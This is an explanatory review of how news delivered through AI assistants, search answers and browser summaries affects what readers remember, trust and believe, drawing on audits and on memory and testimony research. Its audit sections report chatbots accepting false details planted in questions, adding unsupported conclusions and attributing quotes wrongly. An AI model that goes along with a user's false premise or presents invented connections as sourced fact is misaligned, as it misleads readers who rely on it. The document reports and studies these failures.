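# How getting the news through AI affects what people remember, trust and believe

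## What it means to get the news through an AI system

Several kinds of software now reword news before people read it. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, answers questions in conversation, often after searching the web. An AI search answer is an AI-written passage that a search engine shows above or among its links. Google's AI Overviews are the best-known example. Web browsers have added a button that produces an AI summary, a shortened version of the page a person has open. Google Chrome makes its summaries with Gemini and Microsoft Edge with Copilot, while the AI company Perplexity has built the feature into its own browser, Comet. The published report that any of these products draws from is called the source article. Large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text, do the writing by predicting what comes next.

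Few people get their news from AI chatbots, but the number is growing. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of an international survey, reports that 10% of respondents use chatbots for news each week and only 1% call AI their main source. Those figures leave out people who see AI answers in a search engine without asking for them. Researchers have begun to ask whether people who get the news through AI remember different things, trust different people and form different beliefs than they would if they read the original reporting.

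### One event in four places

On 2 February 2026 NASA held a "wet dress rehearsal", a practice countdown with real fuel, for Artemis II, the first crewed flight to the Moon in more than fifty years. Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB, reported on the test the next day in *NASA delays the launch of Artemis II lunar mission* (2026). The article recounts in order how sensors detected a hydrogen leak about an hour into the test, mission managers found several problems and could not finish, and NASA moved the launch to March. It also explains that three Americans and a Canadian will spend ten days flying around the Moon and back. A reader who opens the article only to find the launch date also comes across these details.

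Someone who searched for the mission a few weeks later might have found that report alongside newer ones. By then NASA had repeated the test, named 6 March as the earliest launch date, found a fault in the flow of helium and, as the German broadcaster DW reported, given up on launching before April. Scientific American also covered the helium fault and noted that nobody yet knew whether it matched one on the previous Artemis flight. A page of links shows each report's headline, outlet and usually its date, but the reader has to click to see the body. Unlike a single article, it also puts several reports with different launch dates side by side, so the reader can see that the story is changing.

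An AI search answer would merge those reports into a few sentences with links. It would probably keep the main facts, but in wording that no outlet published. Readers would no longer see the disagreement between March and April, because the system would already have settled it, rightly or wrongly. Google does not show such answers for every query. In the Reuters Institute's examples from Britain, searches for the latest news of the Iran war brought up a row of original reports, while more contextual questions about the war brought up an AI Overview.

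*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 with questions drawn from same-day BBC reports. One was a five-option question about why the first Artemis rehearsal ended early. Claude 4.5 Sonnet searched the web and chose the correct answer. It added that the countdown had stopped with five minutes and fifteen seconds to go, named the part of the launch equipment where hydrogen had leaked, and cited a NASA blog, NBC News and a local news site. That is more detail on this one point than a general news report would give.

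In an ordinary chat, the reader could then ask what a wet dress rehearsal is, or whether the leak endangers the crew. Asking follow-up questions like these is the most common way the Reuters Institute's respondents use chatbots for news. The conversation then depends on what the reader is curious about, and a person who never asks about the launch date may never learn that it moved.

### How a system makes the answer

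A language model on its own has no access to today's news, because its developers train it only on text up to a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. GPT-5's cutoff was more than sixteen months before Suzgun and colleagues ran their test. When they repeated the North American questions with web search switched off, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. It stayed well above the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, because older information often allows a good guess about a new development in a continuing story. Such guesses read exactly like reports, and so does outdated information. DW describes an assistant that named Jens Stoltenberg as NATO's secretary general after Mark Rutte had taken over.

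Products that handle news therefore search first and then write, a method engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. The system interprets the question, retrieves pages, selects passages, generates text and attaches links.

An AI system interprets a question by turning it into search queries. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more narrower queries, reviews the results and may search again. It can use the person's approximate location and saved memories from earlier chats, so two people who type the same words may trigger different searches. Google says it sends out several related queries at once, which it calls query fan-out. A mistake in the question can go uncorrected at this step. When Suzgun and colleagues told GPT-5 that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name, the model supplied one without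 pointing out that it was his father, the civil rights leader, who had died.

The same team traced more than 70% of the errors in its main test to retrieval, meaning that the system found nothing useful or found a different source with different details. That share is approximate, because three language models classified the errors and agreed unanimously on little more than half the cases. For instance, BBC Arabic reported that floods had forced about 180,000 people out of the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir, but GPT-5 found two reports that gave 50,000 and repeated that number. Those reports may well have been right when they appeared. Publishers also affect what a system can find. The BBC restricts AI crawlers, and three of the six systems almost never cited it, although every question came from its reporting.

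An AI system can find good pages and still use the wrong passage. The BBC reported that the Canadian series *Heated Rivalry* cost less than 5 million Canadian dollars (3.6 million US dollars) an episode. Claude found outlets that gave the Canadian-dollar figure, but it used a student paper's "about $3.6 million" and answered that the show cost 3.6 million *Canadian* dollars.

Condensing an article into a summary introduces further errors. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) compared 13,777 American political articles with summaries made by three browsers. A summary might attribute two people's separate statements to both of them. One article said Trump had made "few attempts" at reconciliation with Nikki Haley, but the summary said he had made none. Models also add conclusions that their sources don't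 support. For J-Source's *I used AI chatbots as a source of news for a month*, a journalism professor asked seven systems every morning for Québec's five main stories, and found 111 stories with such conclusions. In one, ChatGPT wrote that an accident had "reignited the debate" on rural road safety, but the article it cited reported no such debate.

A link can be wrong even when the text is right. The professor received a complete, legitimate address in only 37% of responses; others led to a home page or to nothing. OpenAI warns users that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises them to open the source and check. A browser summary avoids much of this problem because the reader has already chosen the page, so the system doesn't have to find one. But it can still use text from outside the article. Xia and colleagues found a summary that had taken the name of a town from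 the title of a video elsewhere on the page.

### What earlier intermediaries left alone

Long before chatbots, much news reached people through companies that had not reported it. Aggregators picked stories, search engines ranked them, and social feeds ordered them to suit each user. Xia and colleagues argue that these older intermediaries influenced which information people saw, whereas language models also determine how it reads. The distinction isn't absolute, since aggregators cut articles down to a headline and a snippet, and a friend who shared a link might add a misleading comment. But the words under the outlet's name were still mostly its own, and readers could click through to the rest.

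Rewriting can change a story without making any statement in it false. One article that Xia and colleagues examined first reported that a fire was under control and then described how it began. The summaries reversed that order, and they scored higher for fear on the model used to rate the texts for emotion. Research on feeds and rankings has no ready measure for such a change because it mainly examines what people were exposed to.

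### The marks of where a claim comes from

A news report contains provenance cues, details that show where its claims come from. Michigan Public's *Crews recover bodies of all 9 skiers killed in California avalanche* (2026), an ordinary daily news story from NPR on a member station's website, has many of them.

| Cue | In the avalanche report | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet | NPR holds the copyright; Michigan Public carries the story | Which organization answers for the text, and what its record is |
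| Byline and author note | Kristin Wright, a newscast editor in Washington | Who did the work, and probably that she did it from a distance |
| Date and update time | 22 February, 12:04 pm Eastern | How fresh the facts are, and that an earlier version existed |
| Named witness or official | Sheriff Shannan Moon, at a news conference | Who vouches for the death toll, and whether she could know it |
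| Route of a statement | An email from the sheriff's office to NPR | That the outlet obtained the statement itself |
| Outside record | The Sierra Avalanche Center's rating of the slide | Where to check the claim independently |
| Credited photograph | A helicopter near Castle Peak, by an AP photographer | That a journalist was near the scene |
| Stated uncertainty | Too early to know about criminal charges | What nobody has established yet |

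Some cues are useful only in combination. A report that WYSU (2026) carried on 18 February predates the recovery of the bodies, and the authorities did not confirm the ninth death until that Saturday. Without the dates, a reader cannot tell that the earlier and later tolls are stages of the same story, and has no way to choose between them.

CNN's name at the top of an article means that CNN stands behind the text, but next to an AI-generated sentence it shows only that the system has linked to CNN, which never approved the sentence. Readers may not notice the difference. In CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), Nick Hagar, a researcher at Northwestern University, reports that people in a small interview study scanned citations for familiar outlets, often without clicking, and reasoned that trust in CNN carried over to the AI.

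Product design can restore some of the source information that is lost when AI rewrites the news. In *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, Budaraju (2026) announced that Google would place more links beside the relevant text, show a website's name when the reader hovers over a link, and label outlets to which the reader subscribes. These changes show readers which outlet the information came from, but they will see the sheriff, the email and the hour of the last update only if the model includes those details or they click through.

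### What researchers measure in readers

Many studies of AI and news are audits, which give a deployed system questions or articles and grade its output. Audits don't measure how that output affects readers. Xia and colleagues, for example, say that they measured changes in content and that the effect on audiences remains an open question. Studies of readers have to choose among outcomes that sound similar but can change independently.

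Recall, the simplest measure, is whether a person can say, an hour or a week later, what stopped the Artemis rehearsal. Picking the cause from a list is easier than producing it unaided, so the two tests can give different results for the same memory. Felt understanding is the person's own rating of how well they grasp the matter, and a smooth summary could raise it without improving recall. Source memory is remembering where they learned the fact, whether from OPB, NASA or a chatbot, and it can fail even when they remember the leak perfectly.

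Trust in the answer on the screen is different from trust in the outlet it cites, and a carelessly written questionnaire will not separate them. An outlet could lose readers' trust because of an error that the AI system introduced.

Belief in a particular claim is narrower. It is how likely the reader thinks the claim is to be true, for example that a hydrogen leak stopped the test. An attitude is an evaluation, such as the view that NASA deserves more money. People can accept every fact in a report without changing their attitude.

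Researchers measure discernment by asking people how strongly they believe a set of true claims and a set of false ones, then subtracting the average for the false claims from the average for the true ones. Suppose readers' average belief is 60 out of 100 for true claims and 40 for false ones, a discernment of 20. After they use an assistant, the averages rise to 75 and 60. Discernment drops to 15 because belief in the false claims rose more, but researchers who asked only about true claims would see only an improvement.

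### AI compared with what

The effect of AI news on what people remember, trust and believe depends on what it is compared with, and the choice of comparison can reverse the finding. Suppose people remember five facts from a full article, three from an AI summary and one from a headline. Readers of the summary remember two fewer facts than if they had read the article, but two more than if they had read only the headline and three more than if they had read no news. Web search is harder to use as a comparison because the result depends on which links people open and how long they spend on them. If an experimenter fixes the reading time, the experiment can't measure the effect of any time AI saves, and saving time is one of the main reasons people give for using it.

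Accuracy scores have the same problem. Suzgun and colleagues did not have time to test human readers on their questions, so their scores don't show whether a person with an ordinary search engine would have done better or worse. They also graded answers against the BBC article. When Grok 4 averaged the viewing figures for *Dawson's Creek* season by season and got 4.95 million, they marked it wrong because the BBC had written "about six million". Grok's answer may have been the better one, judging by the season figures.

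An AI answer also differs from an article in several ways at once. It is shorter and more plainly worded, gives fewer signs of where its information came from, is labeled as coming from a machine, and lets the reader reply. An experiment that compares ChatGPT with a newspaper measures the combined effect of these differences without showing which ones caused it. Researchers can isolate the effect of the label by showing everyone the same text and changing only the named source, but this doesn't show what effect rewriting has.

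The most realistic comparison is with whatever the person would have done without the AI, which varies by reader. In the Reuters Institute's survey, the people most likely to use chatbots for news were those who already followed it most closely, so for many of them the alternative was probably some other form of news. Interviewees in a separate study that CJR describes called chatbots a supplement to reporting. For readers who also open the article, a study would need to measure how the AI answer adds to or interferes with the article's effect. An experiment that gives each group only the answer or only the article cannot detect this.

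## What theories of memory and testimony predict

Most of the theories relevant to AI news are older than the web. Psychologists based theirs on studies using word lists, trivia and army films, and philosophers based theirs on cases of one person telling another something. Each theory gives a reason to expect AI to change some outcome, such as recall or source memory, but several predict opposite effects on the same outcome.

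### Effort and ease

*The Generation Effect* (Slamecka and Graf, 1978) tested the common claim that people remember best what they work out for themselves. Some students read a complete pair of words, such as *rapid* and *fast*. Others saw *rapid* and the letter *f*, and had to come up with the synonym. Everyone said both words aloud. The students who had produced the second word later recognized more of these words and were more confident in their choices. This advantage, known as the generation effect, appeared in all five experiments.

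In the third experiment, the researchers also tested the first word of each pair, which everyone had only read. Generating the second word did not improve recognition of the first. Someone who types a question to a chatbot similarly generates the question but only reads the answer, so the memory benefit might not extend to the answer. But it might, because when one word was the cue for recalling the other, the advantage was no longer limited to the generated words.

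McDaniel and Bugg (2008) argued that the generation effect and several other textbook memory effects depend on how the experimenter arranges the list. People who generate some words and read others remember the generated ones better, but this advantage in free recall often disappears when each person only generates or only reads. One explanation is that generating draws attention to single items and away from their order, which people use to recall a list. News stories have an order too, so effort spent on separate facts may not help a reader remember how one event led to another.

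A person who reads four reports on Artemis II and works out the current launch date has generated the answer, while a person who gets the date from an AI search answer has only read it. The theory therefore predicts that people will remember the date better after a web search than after reading an AI answer. It predicts little about how AI answers compare with articles, since people read both.

Effort can also interfere with learning. Working memory holds only a few things at once. In *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988), John Sweller argued that students who hunt for a solution may use up so much of that capacity that they learn little about the problem. People reading the news might use it up in a similar way by closing pop-ups, comparing time stamps and skipping background that several outlets repeat. A short, clear text removes this work and leaves more capacity for the main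 points.

Reder and Anderson's *A Comparison of Texts and Their Summaries* (1980) supports that prediction. Students who studied summaries about a fifth as long as textbook chapters remembered the main points better than students who studied the chapters. People wrote those summaries, and textbooks contain far more elaboration than news reports, so the gain for news could be smaller. Early work with AI text also suggests that brevity helps memory, though the benefit may depend on how memory is tested. Constable, Rajsic and colleagues' *The paradox of information abundance* (2025) found that people trusted ChatGPT's detailed how-to answers more but remembered Google's shorter ones better. Profeti and Pinzauti's *The Product Manager and the AI Buffer*, a study of 36 people, found that AI summaries helped recognition but not free recall.

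Conversation could combine the two advantages. A reader who asks what a wet dress rehearsal is has to notice their confusion first, and then gets an explanation while they need it. This should help more when the reader restates the story in a question ("so the second delay had a different cause?") than when they tap a suggested follow-up question, because only restating is generation.

### Leaving memory to the device

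In *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), Sparrow, Liu and Wegner proposed that people treat the internet as they treat a knowledgeable spouse or colleague, remembering whom to ask and relying on the other person for the facts. Wegner had earlier named this arrangement transactive memory. In one of the paper's four experiments, participants typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase the statements recalled more of them later than those who believed it would save them. In another, participants remembered which folder held a statement better than they remembered the statement itself.

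The best-known replication failure concerns a different experiment in the same paper. Sparrow and colleagues asked participants hard trivia questions, then had them name the color of words on a screen. Participants were slower to name the color of words such as *Google*, which suggested that the questions had made them think of the internet. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 234 people and found no significant effect. Sparrow objected that they had changed the procedure and used outdated computer terms. A team in Berlin then updated the words and followed Sparrow's comments. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* reports that the team's data from 89 people were five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did.

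Neither replication addressed the finding about saved and erased statements, which matters more for news. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, reproduced it, but only among participants who had seen in a practice round that saving worked. The effect disappeared when the practice round showed that saving was unreliable. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, report a moderate average effect across 35 comparisons, but they combined memory tests with brain measurements and people's ratings of their own intelligence. Individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations, which is too wide a range for the average to mean much.

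Research on cognitive offloading, or letting a tool do mental work, is consistent with the saved-file experiments. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, participants copied a pattern and could look back at the original as often as they liked. Relying on the original made them faster at copying the pattern but worse at remembering it. The results were less consistent when participants knew that a memory test was coming, but few people read the news expecting one.

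Offloading some information may help people remember other information. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone found that saving one file before studying another improved memory for the second, presumably because the first no longer interfered. A reader who trusts an assistant to keep the details of one story might likewise have more attention for the next. Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman (2026), however, found no such benefit in *Digital amnesia*, which reports seven experiments in which 892 students looked at artworks and took screenshots of some of them. The students remembered the captured works less well, and gained nothing in source memory or on a later arithmetic task.

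Theories of memory predict that people will remember less of an AI's answer about the news if they expect to be able to ask again. The same is true of a bookmarked article or an easy search, so AI should reduce memory further only if people find it more dependable or convenient. People may also remember less about where the news came from. After a web search, they may remember a particular outlet to go back to, whereas after a chat they may remember only the chatbot.

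### Remembering who said it

Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out the standard account of source memory in *Source Monitoring* (1993). They argue that the brain usually stores a fact without a label naming its origin, so people work out the origin afterwards from what they remember of how it looked or sounded, where they were, what they felt, and what mental work they did at the time. A vivid memory of a sheriff at a microphone, for example, suggests a broadcast. This inference is usually quick and rough, though people can slow down and reason about it ("I can't have read that on Tuesday, because she hadn't spoken yet").

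*Becoming Famous Overnight* (1989), by Larry Jacoby and colleagues, is a classic demonstration of how people misremember where information came from. Participants read a list of names and were told that none belonged to anyone famous. A day later, they were more likely to judge those names famous than names they had never seen, because the names on the list felt familiar and they had forgotten why. Lindsay and Johnson showed in the same year that such errors also depend on how memory is tested. People who had seen a picture and then read a misleading description of it often said they had seen things that appeared only in the text. When they were asked where each item came from, the confusion largely went away.

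An assistant presents news from the BBC, a student newspaper and a NASA blog in the same typeface and tone. Readers then have fewer differences to help them work out later where a story came from, so the theory predicts that they will confuse outlets more often than if they had read each outlet's own pages. People who searched for a story and clicked on it also have the memory of doing so to draw on. Slamecka and Graf's participants could tell words they had generated from words they had read 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

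The design of the answer could reverse this prediction. Readers may ignore a logo at the top of a page but take in the words "Sheriff Shannan Moon said" because they are part of the sentence. An answer that attributes each claim in its text might then help readers remember who made the claim better than an article they read carelessly. Researchers also have to decide which source counts as correct, because a person who replies "ChatGPT" has correctly remembered the immediate source but may not know that the claim came from the sheriff.

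### When the message outlives the warning

Forgetting a source matters most when the source was a reason for doubt. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues measured American soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks after they watched an army propaganda film. The film's effect was larger at nine weeks. The researchers called this delayed increase in persuasion the sleeper effect, and at first thought the soldiers had forgotten where the message came from.

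Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students the same articles attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. An article on atomic submarines, for instance, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trustworthy sources persuaded more people at first, but that advantage was gone four weeks later. Participants could still name the untrustworthy source when asked, so the researchers changed their explanation to say that people keep both memories, but the message comes to mind without its source.

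The sleeper effect proved hard to reproduce, and by the mid-1970s some reviewers advised psychologists to give up on it. Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues then ran 17 experiments and found that it occurred mostly when the reason for doubt came after the message. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined the results of the existing studies. Agreement rose over time by only 0.08 of a standard deviation among people who had a reason to doubt the message, and fell by a little over 0.2 among those who had a credible source. The rise was larger when the arguments were strong, when the reason for doubt was strong enough to suppress their effect at first, and when people had thought about the message.

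Chatbots usually print their warning that they can make mistakes below the answer, where it is more likely to produce a sleeper effect. A reader who doubts a claim at first could therefore repeat it without hesitation later. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the same reasoning to warning labels on fake news and concludes that they help only briefly. The theory applies only to readers who initially doubt the answer, because those who already trust the assistant have no doubts that could fade. A more general prediction, based on the larger of the two numbers, is that any advantage a respected newspaper has over a chatbot in persuading readers should shrink within weeks.

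### Smoothness and repetition as signs of truth

Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The students' belief in the statements that appeared in every session rose, whether the statements were true or false. The usual explanation of this illusory truth effect is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake that ease, called fluency, for a sign of truth. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found in 1999 that statements in easily legible colors also seemed slightly truer, even without repetition.

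This theory has by far the best replication record of those here. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, repetition raised perceived truth by 0.37 of a standard deviation. The estimate for headlines, which is the most relevant to news, was 0.17, with an interval that only just excludes zero.

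In their comparisons, repeating the gist of a statement in new words increased belief in it at least as much as repeating it exactly, although only 16 of the 366 results come from such tests. A claim that a reader meets in an AI answer and again in an article could therefore gain credibility even if the wording differs. The reader may also mistake the article for independent confirmation when the AI's answer was based on that article. When experimenters gave participants a reason to distrust the source, however, repetition made statements seem *less* true. An AI system that repeats a dubious outlet's claim without naming the outlet removes that protection.

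AI could also weaken the effect. A page of search results may show the same claim in six headlines, whereas an AI answer states it once. When participants judged the truth of each statement on first seeing it, repeating the statements later had almost no effect (0.10, with an interval that includes zero). A person who asks an assistant whether a rumor is true has begun to make that judgment. Fluency is a useful cue to truth when most of what people read is accurate. But when a system writes its errors as smoothly as its facts, fluency raises belief in both without changing how well people tell them apart.

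If repeated claims gain credibility because people forget where they first saw them, the effect of repetition should grow over the following weeks, whereas if fluency is responsible, it should fade. *The Trajectory of Truth* compared delays from minutes to a month and found that the effect shrank as the delay grew. An experiment on AI news that tests belief only once, right after reading, will probably overstate the effect of fluency and miss any sleeper effect.

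### Whether a hearer needs a reason to trust

Philosophers use "testimony" for any case of learning something by being told it, and they ask when readers are justified in trusting it, not just whether they will. David Hume held in 1748 that people trust what others say because they have found that reports usually match the facts. Philosophers call this position reductionism because it reduces trust in testimony to ordinary evidence. Thomas Reid replied in 1764 that children believe what they hear long before they could have gathered such evidence, and that this disposition is natural and proper in human beings.

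Modern philosophers disagree about how much people can check what they are told. C. A. J. Coady argued in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody has personally checked more than a small fraction of what they have heard against the facts, and that most attempts to do so rely on other people's word. Tyler Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) concludes that a person may accept any intelligible claim that someone presents as true, unless there is a stronger reason not to. Elizabeth Fricker thought this view licensed gullibility. She conceded that a hearer cannot verify testimony in general, but argued that a hearer can and should watch the particular speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence.

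AI answers pose a problem for both sides. Burge infers a rational source from an intelligible message, and probable truth from a rational source, but it is at best disputed whether a language model is a rational source. Fricker's hearer listens for hesitation, evasion or confusion, but a language model's guesses read just like its well-sourced answers. Readers who cannot monitor the speaker can still follow Hume and ask how often this kind of system gets this kind of question right. People come to trust thermometers this way, without any assumption of sincerity. But this approach needs a track record, and when a product changes its model every few months, its old record keeps becoming less relevant.

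*Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (Alvin Goldman, 2001) considers how a novice who cannot assess a subject can choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, including how well each answers the other; whether other experts agree; credentials or appraisals by other specialists; the two experts' interests and biases; and their past records. Agreement counts for little if the other experts merely repeat what the first one said.

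An AI answer that merges reports can strip out nearly all of this, along with any sign that the sources disagreed. But a chatbot can also collect the evidence that Goldman asks for. In a minute it can lay out both sides' arguments, look up who funds an institute and find what a forecaster said last year, which few newspaper readers would do by hand. The novice then has to decide whether to trust the assistant's account of the experts. That may be easier than judging the experts directly, because people can test an assistant on questions whose answers they already know.

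### What a reader may believe when nobody stands behind the wording

An assistant could combine details from two reputable reports into a false sentence, such as "A hydrogen leak has pushed the Artemis II launch back to April." OPB reported the leak, while DW reported the April date and attributed the delay to a helium fault. Neither outlet reported that a hydrogen leak had delayed the launch to April.

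Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that the special value of testimony comes from the speaker's assurance. Someone who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, and you can hold them to it. On that view, the AI's sentence about the leak isn't testimony from anyone. Jennifer Lackey argues in *Learning from Words* (2008) that what matters is whether the statement is reliable, not whether the speaker believes it. In her example, a teacher privately rejects evolution but teaches it accurately because the curriculum requires it, and the pupils come to know something the teacher doesn't believe. If she is right, a reader can gain knowledge from a system that believes nothing, provided it reliably produces true sentences.

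Newspapers have also long blended agency reports, but an editor answers for the result and prints a correction if it is wrong. No single person answers for a Wikipedia article, though readers can see who changed what. An AI company vouches, at most, for its product in general, and nobody there has read the particular sentence a user receives.

The connections an AI answer draws between claims deserve more caution than the claims themselves. Suppose that outlets get a claim right 95% of the time and that an AI system relays claims correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the reader gets a correct claim about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), and an answer that combines three such claims gets all three right only about 74% of the time. The words that connect the claims, such as "because" or "despite", can also be wrong even when all three claims are correct. If the system has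 a good record of relaying reports, a reader is entitled to believe "DW reported that NASA has ruled out a launch before April" almost as firmly as if DW's page were open. But if no cited report states the cause of the delay, the reader has only the system's record of drawing conclusions as a reason to believe its explanation.

### Predictions to check against the evidence

The table treats the philosophical theories as predictions about behavior, specifically about whether readers' trust varies with what would justify it. The comparison in each row is part of the prediction.

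| Outcome | Expected direction | Theory behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of main points, AI summary against full article | Higher | Cognitive load |
| Free recall, AI answer against one's own web search | Lower | Generation and effortful processing |
| Recall after asking follow-up questions, against reading the same text | Higher, mainly for what readers put into their own words | Generation |
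| Recall when readers expect to be able to ask again | Lower, if they consider the system reliable | Offloading |
| Memory for the original outlet or witness, AI answer against article | Lower, unless the answer names them in its sentences | Source monitoring |
| Persuasive advantage of a trusted outlet over a distrusted AI, after several weeks | Smaller | Sleeper effect |
| Belief in a claim that readers meet again in other words | Slightly higher, for true and false claims alike | Repetition and fluency |
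| Discernment, smooth text against rougher text with the same content | Unchanged, while belief in both true and false claims rises | Fluency |
| Trust in accurate answers against trust in inaccurate ones | Little difference, unless readers can see sources or a track record | Fricker on monitoring; Goldman on novices |

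## Audits of AI answers: accuracy, tone and sources

How much these predictions matter depends on what AI systems give people to read. Forgetting where a claim came from does little harm if the claim was right, and smooth prose is a problem mainly when it contains errors. Auditors have graded tens of thousands of AI answers and summaries. Their headline figures seem to contradict each other, since almost half of all answers have a serious fault by one count, while one sentence in forty contradicts its source by another.

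### The broadcasters' baseline

The best-known audit started at the BBC. In December 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*, 45 BBC journalists graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 100 questions about the news. They found significant problems in 51% of them. The BBC then repeated the test on a larger scale with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters.

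For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of the same four assistants in late May and early June 2025. These were real audience questions, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Broadcasters could add questions about their own countries, which brought the total to more than 3,000 answers, but the published percentages cover only the 2,709 graded answers to the shared questions.

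Journalists at each broadcaster judged whether an answer was accurate, matched its sources, separated opinion from fact, avoided slanting the broadcaster's own reporting, and gave a non-expert enough context. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant issues in 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy and 14% for context. Including minor issues, 81% of answers had some kind of problem.

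Gemini raised these figures, with a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three products. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34% and the sourcing figure about 18%. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio sketch as if it were news reporting, added words to the quotation, and linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the quoted material.

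The prompts may have contributed to these problems. Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which helps explain why Gemini went to Radio France for an answer. Few people ask for news that way, and the instruction gives an assistant one more thing to get wrong. The results also depended on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of the answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The figure was 40% for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and almost any short answer to that question would probably strike some journalist as lacking context. Even so, the assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

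To see whether the assistants had improved, the EBU compared only the BBC's results from the two rounds. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The comparison is imperfect because the second round switched to free versions of the products, which could hide some of the progress. At a United Nations event in Geneva in July 2026, the EBU called for enforceable accountability from AI companies. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 45% figure as the evidence, although the assistants had written those answers more than a year earlier and their makers have released new models since.

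A more recent audit found better results, though it used a much smaller set of questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. Two kinds of error recurred. Chatbots presented old information as current, and several described rules that apply in only one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A few chatbots also changed their answers from one day to the next, which a single round of questions would have missed.

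### One detail at a time

Suzgun and colleagues set a narrower task in their February 2026 test of six chatbots. Every day for two weeks, they had Gemini 3 Flash write 25 multiple-choice questions from the new reports of each of six BBC services: North American (in English), Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each of the 2,100 questions was about a single detail, such as a figure, a date or a place.

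Gemini 3 Flash did best, answering 95.6% of the questions correctly, followed by Grok 4 (95.0%), Gemini 3 Pro (93.7%), Claude 4.5 Sonnet (90.4%) and GPT-5 (85.0%). GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%. In 2022, the best systems of this type answered about 60% of the questions correctly in a comparable test drawn from weekly news quizzes.

However, few people give a chatbot five answers to choose from. The researchers repeated the test on one day in April with and without the options, and average accuracy fell from 87% with them to about 71% without them. Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 percentage points and GPT-4o mini lost 22. The lower figure better reflects the accuracy someone would get by typing in a question this detailed. Many questions people ask about the news are easier, such as who won or when something starts.

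Every system did worst in Hindi, where accuracy averaged 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches tended to return English pages that covered the same subject with different details. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources put the share at 10% to 12%, and the models used the English number. For questions in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi outlet. Two features of the test probably exaggerate the gap. The researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favor English pages, and BBC Hindi carries more local stories, on which the models were less accurate in every language. But accuracy was still lower in Hindi when the team compared only stories about education.

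The retrieval failures described earlier account for more than 70% of the errors, while misreading the right source accounts for only 3%. An AI system given the right page is therefore much more reliable than one that has to find it, which helps explain why browser summaries do better than chatbots in some audits.

Accuracy fell when the question contained a mistake. For four days the researchers altered questions about North American news so that each included one false detail, and added "insufficient information" as a sixth option. One question, about the California avalanche, asked for the makeup of the group of six survivors, but the BBC article described the nine people who had died. A model that applied that description to the survivors would choose an option that seemed to fit. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 88% to 19%, close to the rate expected from guessing, and Grok 4's fell from 96%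 to 70%.

Those scores overstate how often a reader would be misled, because a model could warn of the mistake and still choose the wrong option. Claude flagged 78% of the false details but chose correctly only 46% of the time. A better measure is the share of questions in which the model accepted the falsehood, which ranged from 20% for Gemini 3 Pro to 64% for GPT-5. The test had only 100 questions per model, its mistakes were deliberately subtle, and it didn't measure how often real questions contain such errors. People who half remember a story, and who most need correcting, presumably ask such questions fairly often.

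### What a summary keeps

Xia and colleagues studied AI summaries of given articles, so retrieval wasn't a factor. They used political articles published by 15 American outlets between January 2024 and June 2025, and collected summaries from the browsers Chrome, Edge and Comet in February and March 2026. GPT-5.5 then split the 41,331 summaries into sentences and compared each sentence with the article.

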